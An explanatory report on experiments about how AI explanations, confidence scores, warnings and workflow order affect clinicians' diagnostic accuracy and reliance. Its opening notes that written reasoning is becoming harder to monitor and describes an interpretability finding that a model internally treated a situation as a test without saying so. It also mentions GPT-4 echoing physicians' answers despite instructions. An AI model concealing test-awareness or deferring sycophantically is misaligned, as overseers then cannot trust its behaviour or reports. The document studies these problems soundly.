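Written reasons might matter less if researchers could see directly what a model was computing. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

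One reason for Anthropic's shift is that written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, the faithfulness results for 2025 models could be too optimistic for later models.

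*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer techniques, which translates a model's internal activity into text. The researchers train one model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt pattern is to the original, the more information the description must have carried. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test when its written output did not mention this, and the researchers used other methods to corroborate such findings. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward faithfulness, so, as with any other explanation, it remains a question whether the descriptions are faithful to what the model is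 doing.

Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools of this kind, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The tools also require access to the model's internal activity, which a hospital or bank using a closed model through a vendor will not normally have.

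## Experiments in which clinicians see explanations

Researchers test how explanations affect clinicians' decisions by showing some clinicians an AI's answer alone and others the same answer with an explanation. A useful explanation should help clinicians reject more of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, whereas a merely persuasive explanation makes them accept more of both. Either kind can raise average accuracy, as the used-car experiment showed, so researchers can distinguish them only by measuring how often clinicians accept right and wrong answers separately.

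### Early experiments with chest X-rays

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 223 physicians in the US and Canada were asked to review eight chest X-rays, each with a proposed diagnosis. Of these physicians, 106 were radiologists and 117 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often read X-rays with little formal training. Each physician saw some X-rays with arrows pointing to the abnormality and some without. On the six cases that the researchers could analyse, the arrows raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points. The radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance.

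This is weak evidence that the two groups differ, because the gap between the gains is small and the radiologists had little room to improve. A more serious problem is that all the advice was correct and the researchers scored a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with it, so the experiment measured only whether physicians accepted correct advice. Arrows that made physicians agree with any advice would have produced the same result. In an earlier study with the same X-rays, physicians had often failed to reject wrong advice.

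*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) also tested bad advice. In this study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. They judged two cases unaided and six with AI predictions, three of them from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

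The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time unaided. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant, with a plausible range of −2.7 to 7.2 points. Even at the top of that range, the biased model with explanations would still have lowered accuracy by about four points.

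According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had a good reason to doubt the prediction. But the explanations do not seem to have made clinicians trust the biased predictions more, since those predictions did no more harm with explanations than without them. Most likely, most clinicians made little use of the explanations.

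### Written rationales for skin images

People may find a written argument easier to follow than a highlighted image, and also harder to resist. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published on 4 August 2026. One display showed an AI's prediction with its confidence, and the other three showed the prediction with a heatmap, similar images or a written rationale.

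GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, wrote the rationales. The researchers gave it each image with another model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to justify that diagnosis. The rationales therefore could not describe how the other model had reached its answer.

In the first experiment, 623 laypeople each judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% alone to 75.8% with the AI's help, still below the AI's own 83.3% (ten of the 12 images).

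| What laypeople saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, which is the pattern persuasion would produce. Compared with the prediction alone, the written rationale raised laypeople's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. With effects of that size, the rationale would raise their average accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time, since 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) = 0.58. If the experiment had reported only the overall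 figures, the written rationale would have looked like the best design.

The rationales rarely contained invented signs. For one harmless mole that the AI had labelled a melanoma, the rationale was "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but an unusual harmless mole can also be somewhat asymmetrical. The participants had just read a tutorial on the warning signs, so they could look for asymmetry, but they lacked the experience to judge how much it matters.

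Xu and colleagues also found that the people who deferred to the AI had been less accurate to begin with (65.8%, against 72.5% for the others). They suggest that the users who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but the way they measured deference partly produces this result. They counted people as deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI was right, which meant answering incorrectly both times it was wrong. Someone who is good at spotting melanoma is less likely to do that, whatever they think of the AI.

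The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task: naming up to three possible skin diseases, in order of likelihood, from a photograph alone. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Without AI help, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the written rationale raised it by 17.7. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy with any of the displays.

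*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. Their average was highest in that condition, but the 8.1-point gap was not statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that written rationales did not detectably improve these physicians' accuracy.

It is also uncertain whether the physicians resisted wrong advice. Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. The laypeople started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. To show resistance, researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's particular wrong diagnosis.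 Accuracy does not measure this, because a physician who rejects the AI's wrong answer and gives a different wrong answer scores the same as one who copies it.

The physicians also did not use much of the AI's good advice. The AI was right about 80% of the time, but the physicians it helped gave the right answer first only 33% of the time, though they included it among their three answers about 60% of the time. They may have been wary of the AI in general rather than skilled at spotting its errors.

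A comparison with medical students is somewhat better evidence that training helps. Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 students, and deferential participants were more common among them than among the physicians. The written rationales may also have helped physicians judge when they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 for physicians who saw the rationales, compared with 0.08 for physicians without AI. A doctor who can tell when a diagnosis is doubtful can refer the patient to a specialist.

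### Three formats in radiology

The best-known positive result for written reasoning comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a study of 101 working American radiologists. They received 20 real cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. Each of the other three groups saw GPT-4 output in one format: a short standard answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

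Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with the control group. The standard answer raised it by 5.0 points and the ranked list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their data on how often radiologists followed the advice do not clearly support this conclusion.

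| GPT-4's output | Followed: standard answer | Followed: ranked list | Followed: step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about equally often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) and with the standard answer (30.6%). The reasoning made them neither better nor worse at rejecting errors, whereas it made laypeople in the skin experiment worse. The radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was wrong as when it was right, so there is little sign that they checked it. They may have recognised the diagnosis from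 the images and skimmed the reasoning.

Part of the benefit probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave the standard answer. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so the one extra correct answer in every 20 cases could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points that separated the two groups. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better. They found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but as they point out, this check excludes the cases where the choice of format made the most difference. With only about 25 radiologists in each group, the study doesn't settle whether step-by-step reasoning helps beyond improving the advice.

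The poor result for the ranked list is more striking, because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it between 63% and 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on it. If so, listing alternatives can make doctors less likely to doubt the AI, even though it seems likely to have the opposite effect. This result also rests on few cases, since GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20.

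The language model working alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so agreeing with it more often, for whatever reason, would tend to raise their accuracy.

### Clinicians who did worse with explanations

Group averages can also hide opposite reactions among individuals. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a University of Oxford study, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The participants judged 65 images at each of three stages: unaided, with a model's estimate, and with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of earlier scans, much as a clinician might think that a fetus looks like one seen at 30 weeks.

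Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days unaided to 15.7 days with the model's estimate. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, a further drop that could easily be due to chance. The model's own average error was 9.4 days. Individuals varied widely, with some participants' estimates becoming more accurate and others' less. One participant's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

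Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them did tend to have improved, although self-reports have matched behaviour badly elsewhere. The correlation is fragile because there were only ten participants, but if it held up, a hospital could let staff switch off explanations they find unhelpful.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured reliance in a way that suits numerical estimates. They counted it as appropriate when participants relied on a model estimate that was better than their own, or did not rely on one that was worse. Reliance was appropriate 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant change. With explanations, participants ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they relied on a worse one, so underreliance was the bigger problem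 here. This was despite the task being unfamiliar, as clinicians normally date a pregnancy from measurements, not by eye. Some may have rejected explanations that did not match their own way of judging.

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024; journal version 2025), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested whether more explanation is better. In their study, from the Stevens Institute of Technology and Lehigh University, 28 clinicians who work on breast cancer, mostly radiologists and oncologists, classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant in rounds of ten. After an unaided round, they saw the AI's label alone, then the label with a probability for each diagnosis, then also the tumour's estimated location, and finally a location marked with areas of high and low confidence. The AI was right 81% of the time.

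More explanation did not reliably improve trust or accuracy. But everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have hidden a real effect or created a false one. The interface also made agreement easy, because clinicians had to enter their own diagnosis only if they rated their agreement with the AI below the midpoint of the scale. Someone with no firm view could move on without entering a diagnosis.

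### Why the results differ

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments from 27 articles in many fields. People who had an AI with explanations did better than people with no AI, but only slightly better than people who had the AI without explanations. The latter comparison covered 7,706 participants. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true average gain may be smaller.

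The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

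A small average gain of this kind could come from persuasion alone, and some experiments cannot detect persuasion because they leave out wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues left it out because, with only eight cases, a few bad suggestions might have led physicians to dismiss the AI. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also used only correct advice, to keep the study short. Such experiments can show that an explanation makes good advice easier to accept, which is useful when clinicians would otherwise ignore it, but they are not evidence that the explanation makes a tool safer.

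Expertise probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Written rationales led laypeople to follow more bad advice, while radiologists followed bad advice no more often with step-by-step reasoning than without it. But these groups did different tasks with different tools. Expertise also does not predict who gains from a good explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone, and the gain was unrelated to their experience.

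That result is one of the more encouraging ones, possibly because of the kind of explanation the system gives. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2023) describes a system that checks for specific signs of melanoma and diagnoses the disease if it finds at least two. It then names the signs and outlines where it found them. A dermatologist can look inside each outline and decide whether the sign is there. If the system found only two signs and one of them is not there, the diagnosis no longer follows. Most heatmaps don't allow this check, because they show which parts of the image the model used but not what it concluded from them.

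Clinicians can check only the part of the AI's reasoning that the display shows. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists used an AI that works out how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions and catch local mistakes, but it did not let them judge how the system had combined those lesions into a stage. This evidence comes from interviews rather than measured accuracy. It suggests that Haag may have found no difference between broad types of explanation because a heatmap can be easy to check in one task and useless in another.

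Users can still miss an AI's error even when they are able to check its explanation. The laypeople could look for asymmetry in a mole, and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could see that the AI had focused on bone density. An explanation seems most likely to expose an error when it makes a definite claim, the user knows enough to test that claim, and finding it false would clearly undermine the AI's answer. This hypothesis fits the results, but no experiment has yet varied the three conditions separately.

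### Reporting reliability instead of reasons

Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) argue in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* that physicians mainly need to know how far to rely on a particular piece of advice, and that a medical rationale is a poor guide to that. They want developers to build tools that instead show calibrated confidence, warnings when a patient is unlike those in the training data, and relevant reference cases.

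The skin experiments give this proposal some support. The plainest display, a prediction with a confidence score, misled laypeople least when the AI was wrong and gave physicians the highest average accuracy. Laypeople's accuracy with this display still fell by 14.6 points when the AI was wrong. Every display included a confidence score, so the experiments do not show that the score itself helped.

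*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by the Stevens researchers Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), looks at confidence scores more directly. It reports that low scores made clinicians slower and less inclined to agree, while high scores increased their trust. The clinicians were evidently responding to the scores, as Cabitza and Parimbelli would hope, but the high scores also led to overreliance and lower diagnostic accuracy.

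The proposal calls for *calibrated* confidence, so the harm does not refute it. Following a high, calibrated score should make clinicians more accurate, unless they would have done even better alone. A fall in accuracy therefore suggests that the scores were too high for at least some of the images. That would not be surprising, since the developers had trained the model on only 780 public images. A badly calibrated score can mislead people just as a fluent rationale can, so a hospital that wants to display confidence scores should first check them against its own patients.

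Reference cases have a similar weakness. In the skin experiments, the similar images all had the diagnosis the AI predicted. When the AI was wrong, people saw three examples of the wrong disease, and laypeople lost 17.0 points. Also showing the closest images with a *different* diagnosis would give users something to weigh against the AI's answer. The Oxford explanations also drew on earlier scans and brought no clear average gain. None of these experiments tested warnings about unfamiliar patients.

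Reliability reports would also miss some errors. A model that wrongly associates old age with a disease may give high-confidence predictions for elderly patients, and it may have been trained on thousands of them, so neither a confidence score nor a warning about unfamiliar patients would necessarily flag the problem. The explanations in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did reveal this kind of error to anyone who knew what to look for. That is a good reason to keep producing explanations, though perhaps for hospital teams that review hundreds of cases before adopting a tool. Such a team is much more likely to notice that the tool keeps highlighting bone than a doctor who sees one highlighted X-ray while treating a patient.

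## Experiments on when and how advice is shown

Besides choosing how to explain the AI's answer, designers decide whether clinicians see it before or after forming their own view, whether doubtful answers carry a warning, and whether to show an answer at all. All of this assumes that a clinician should review the AI's work, which some doctors now dispute.

### Whether a clinician improves on the AI alone

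In 2025, Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to a summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved the clinicians' performance, but clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) quotes the review's conclusion that clinicians using AI did not outperform AI alone.

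Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist, and three co-authors went further in an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that once an AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, asking doctors to correct its errors will probably lower accuracy. Their evidence includes a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing people with an AI improved results when the people were already better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. Two co-authors have a financial interest in the question. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI venture, and Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI.

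The 52-study review supports only part of the essay's argument, because a human-AI pair that does no better than the AI alone may do just as well. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) supports the argument more directly. It reanalyses data from six clinical settings, and in all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone.

Defenders of human review can reply that these averages hide the cases in which a person corrects the AI. *Beyond AI advice* reports enough detail to count them. Across ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. When it wrongly contradicted a person who was right, the person kept the right answer in 80% of cases. When it correctly contradicted a person who was wrong, the person switched in only 34%. Assuming that people kept their answers when the AI agreed with them, 100 typical cases would go roughly like this:

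| Who was right at first | Cases | Right after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI | 21 | 7.1 |
| Only the person | 13 | 10.4 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73.5 |

In about 10 of every 100 cases, people corrected an error the AI would have made, but in about 14 they rejected its correct answer. Their accuracy was therefore 3.5 points lower than the AI's, though 4.5 points higher than it would have been without the AI. Keeping people involved would still be worthwhile if the errors they caught were on average at least a third more harmful than the ones they introduced. People working with the AI would also have matched its accuracy if they had accepted about half of its correct objections instead of a third.

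In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI to review requests for a court to rule against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. They generally did better than either the AI or people working alone, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. Judging each legal requirement separately may have helped, because reviewers could concentrate on one definite question at a time.

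That result may not apply to other kinds of checking. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks relevant to overseeing AI. With the kinds of assistance tested, people corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose.

Most of the medical evidence comes from written or simulated cases, where someone has already gathered the facts. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, accepts that AI will often beat doctors on such cases, but objects that doctors provide much more in a visit than a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The American Medical Association also wants to keep doctors involved. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them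 in an emergency room.

Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, who co-wrote the essay, answered Wachter with a study of 461 real visits. An AI questioned patients by online chat and recommended treatment. Its recommendations were better than those of the physicians, who had access to them. But Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that these were virtual urgent-care visits for simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary. In 21% of cases, the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything. The physicians were also busy and may not have read the recommendations.

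Emanuel and colleagues are probably right about average accuracy on narrow tasks where the AI is clearly better. The study of real visits suggests that the AI could handle simple cases it is confident about and doctors could take the rest. It does not show that doctors add nothing to the harder cases.

### The doctor first or the AI first

People reject much good advice after settling on an answer, so it might help to show them the AI's answer first, though they may then anchor on it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4.

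In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into the system and read its suggested diagnoses and next steps before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's assessment and revised or kept their answers. Both groups could also see a synthesis that marked where the physician and the AI agreed or disagreed and gave brief arguments for and against each diagnosis.

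The AI-first group scored 85%. The AI-second group scored 75% before seeing the AI's advice and 82% after. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted physicians' scores. The 3-point gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from −1.7 to 7.6 points and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. The AI-first group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the score that matter most to a patient. That difference was statistically significant, though Everett and colleagues call the whole trial exploratory.

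One possible reason is that the AI's second opinions were not very independent of the physician's. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases in which the physician answered first with 29 in which the AI did. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the physician-first cases, but in only 3% of the AI-first cases. The model did not always disregard the physician's answers, even though it was instructed to. A doctor who asks for a second opinion in this way may get their own opinion back with new arguments for it. Developers could prevent this by running the model on the case alone and adding the doctor's answer only when comparing the two.

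The trial cannot show how much the synthesis helped, because no group used the AI without it. In an earlier trial with the same cases, ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly help physicians, and Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the difference. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one, so experience could explain some of the improvement. The AI also failed to display the synthesis in 10% of the AI-second cases.

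Advice made some answers worse. In the AI-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The 52-study review found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician and the AI worked one after the other. Neither result is much reason for a hospital to make doctors answer before seeing the AI's advice.

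### Forced reflection

Making people answer first is one version of cognitive forcing, an older idea of designing tasks so that people have to think before they accept a suggestion. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with people recruited online, who chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people disliked the ones that worked best.

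The idea has done less well in medicine. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes a more recent test, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In it, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

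One group judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their performance. In the last stage, when every AI answer was wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, that gap does not prove that answering first does harm. But if the technique works at all, it should have helped in that stage, where physicians only had to keep a right answer.

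Making people answer first may have failed because it helps only those whose first answer is worth defending. A physician who is unsure what a murmur means can commit to a guess and still give it up when the AI disagrees. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* adds that a second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons, and forcing a doctor to answer first does nothing for cases that both the doctor and the AI get wrong.

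Forced reflection can also improve accuracy less than its supporters tend to assume. In the ten datasets from *Beyond AI advice*, people abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one in only about 2.6 cases out of 100. Eliminating overreliance would therefore have raised accuracy by only about 2.6 percentage points, while underreliance lowered it by almost 14. Some of that underreliance may have come from anchoring, since people had answered before they saw the AI's advice.

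*Beyond AI advice* proposes that one person and the AI judge each case independently and, if they disagree, that a second person who has not yet taken a position break the tie. When the AI was right, the tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people changed their own minds. This takes a second professional's time, but only for disputed cases. Radiology departments that already have two doctors read each scan could probably try this most easily.

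### Warnings about particular answers

Forced reflection slows people down on every case, including the many in which the AI is right. A warning can direct their attention to the doubtful cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* with 72 AI-trained physicians. Their earlier trial had suggested that training was not enough, because even trained physicians reasoned less well when some of the AI's suggestions contained planted errors (Bihorac, 2026, *When you work with intelligent machines*).

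Each physician in the new trial judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The design they tested combined a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests with a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. The case rating and light came from averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. A control group saw the recommendations alone.

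Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The gain is encouraging, but it is an average across flawed and sound recommendations, so scores could still have fallen where amber lights made doctors doubt good advice.

Any such cost would weigh more in ordinary use, because half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If the warnings made no difference when the advice was sound, physicians must have gained 15.2 points when it was flawed. With a tool that is wrong in 10% of cases, the same effects would raise the average score by only 1.5 points. Suppose instead that the warnings cost physicians 2 points when the advice was sound. They must then have gained 17.2 points when it was flawed to produce the same overall result. At a 10% error rate, the net effect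 would be:

0.10 × 17.2 − 0.90 × 2 = −0.08 points

So even slight harm when the advice is sound would cancel the warnings' benefit in ordinary use. But the warnings might just as well have helped with sound advice too, since a green light could persuade a hesitant doctor to accept it. A hospital should want figures for both sound and unsound advice before it buys such a system.

It should also test the warnings on mistakes the tool makes on its own. Three other language models may easily spot an error that a researcher has planted in ChatGPT's answer but are less likely to spot one they would make themselves, perhaps because all four models learned from the same misleading articles. The light would then be green for some of the most dangerous errors. The trial also does not show whether the light caused the gain, because the same physicians saw the general reminder.

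### Evidence or critique in place of an answer

Even with warnings, the doctor still has to accept or reject a finished recommendation. This works better for questions with a right answer than for questions such as how much fluid to give a patient with sepsis. Extra fluid can raise dangerously low blood pressure, but it can also collect in the lungs, and guidelines cannot specify the best balance for every patient. Developers have built several systems that recommend sepsis treatment plans, but *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that no hospital has adopted any of them. Experts often find that AI advice repeats what they already know in simple cases and is least helpful in hard ones.

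Sivaraman and colleagues propose treating a display as a set of "reasoning cues", pieces of information that might help the doctor reason about the case, such as something unusual about the patient or what other doctors did in similar cases. In one of their prototypes, the doctor selects a treatment plan, and the software estimates the risk that the patient will need a second-line drug under that plan. The doctor can try another plan and see how the estimate changes. A recommendation can be one of the cues, but the display doesn't have to be built around it.

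Researchers observed and interviewed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating complex sepsis cases with different combinations of eight cues. Each cue tended to affect reasoning differently. For example, some helped physicians resolve contradictory information, while others made them consider alternatives or settle on a plan. Physicians valued a cue when it was relevant to the part of the decision they were working on and added to what they already knew, so the same cue could help at one moment and distract a few minutes later.

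This is good evidence about how doctors use such information, but it does not show that they chose better treatments. That would have been hard to measure in written cases, because the best treatment is often unknown when the doctor has to choose. For the same reason, the formula for joint accuracy does not apply, as there is no agreed right answer to accept or reject. Cues can also mislead doctors. If most doctors gave similar patients too much fluid, a display of what they did would encourage the next doctor to do the same.

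An AI could also critique the doctor's own plan instead of making a recommendation. Everett and colleagues' synthesis included such a critique, which listed the evidence for and against each diagnosis the physician had proposed. A critique seems well suited to a doctor who already has a view, since it gives them something specific to check. But a model that tends to agree with its user will critique plans poorly, and the overlap in the AI-second group suggests that GPT-4 had this problem. Developers would need to test whether newer models do better.

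### What changes after the first session

The physicians in Everett and colleagues' study used the system for at most an hour, and those in Qazi and colleagues' study saw six cases. Clinicians who use a tool every day may start to accept its advice without checking it, begin to ignore its alerts, or learn where it is reliable and use it better. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 took any account of such changes.

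Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a longer trial should separate. Suppose four groups of doctors take part in an eight-week trial, with these invented results in the final week:

| Weeks 1 to 7 | Week 8 | Accuracy in week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 75% |
| No AI | AI | 83% |
| AI | AI | 79% |
| AI | No AI | 72% |

The immediate effect is the gain for doctors using the tool for the first time, 83 − 75 = 8 points. The habituation effect is the difference between regular and first-time users, 79 − 83 = −4 points. These add up to the global effect, the gain from having the tool all along, 79 − 75 = 4 points. The skilling effect measures any loss of unaided skill by comparing doctors who have just lost the tool with doctors who never had it, 72 − 75 = −3 points.

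A one-session experiment measures roughly the immediate effect. In this example, it would show a gain of 8 points, twice the hospital's gain after two months.

Running the trial for longer does not always correct the error. In many trials, whether the doctor sees the AI's advice is randomized for each patient. The same doctor then treats some patients with the tool and others without it, and habits formed with the tool carry over to the patients treated without it. If occasional use had the same effects as constant use, such a trial would compare 79% with 72% and show a gain of 7 points instead of 4. The extra 3 points would come from doctors becoming worse at working without the tool.

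Assigning each doctor to have the tool throughout or not at all avoids this problem and gives the correct global effect. But it cannot show whether a gain of 4 points came from a tool that always helped a little or from one that helped a lot at first and then less each week. The hospital might want to redesign only the second.

Wang and Baiocchi's solution is a "stepped double wedge". Some doctors have the tool throughout, some never have it, some start using it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times. At each stage, the researchers can compare new users, regular users, recent users and non-users, as in the table. Dividing the doctors into so many groups makes each estimate less precise, so researchers who only want to estimate the global effect need fewer doctors if they use the simpler design.

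Wang and Baiocchi have so far tested the design with mathematics and simulations, not in a hospital. They assume that the tool stays the same throughout and that doctors do not influence one another's decisions. Neither assumption is very realistic for a language model that the vendor updates every few months and that colleagues discuss with each other. An update halfway through would leave regular users with habits they had formed on an older version.

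Even an imperfect trial of this kind would be valuable for Qazi and colleagues' traffic light. The light is new and noticeable to someone judging six cases, but after several hundred, doctors might stop noticing amber or start treating green as permission not to check. A hospital could test this by switching the light on, and later off, for different doctors in different months.

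## Trials of training for professional users

A hospital that cannot redesign a vendor's screen can still train the people who use it. A course in AI literacy should help staff correct more of the AI's errors (raising *s*) without rejecting more of its right answers (which would lower *r*). To show that a course does this, researchers must compare people who took it with people who did not. Two trials in Pakistan that are often cited as evidence about training do not allow this comparison, because every doctor in them had taken a course.

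### Trained doctors with and without GPT-4o

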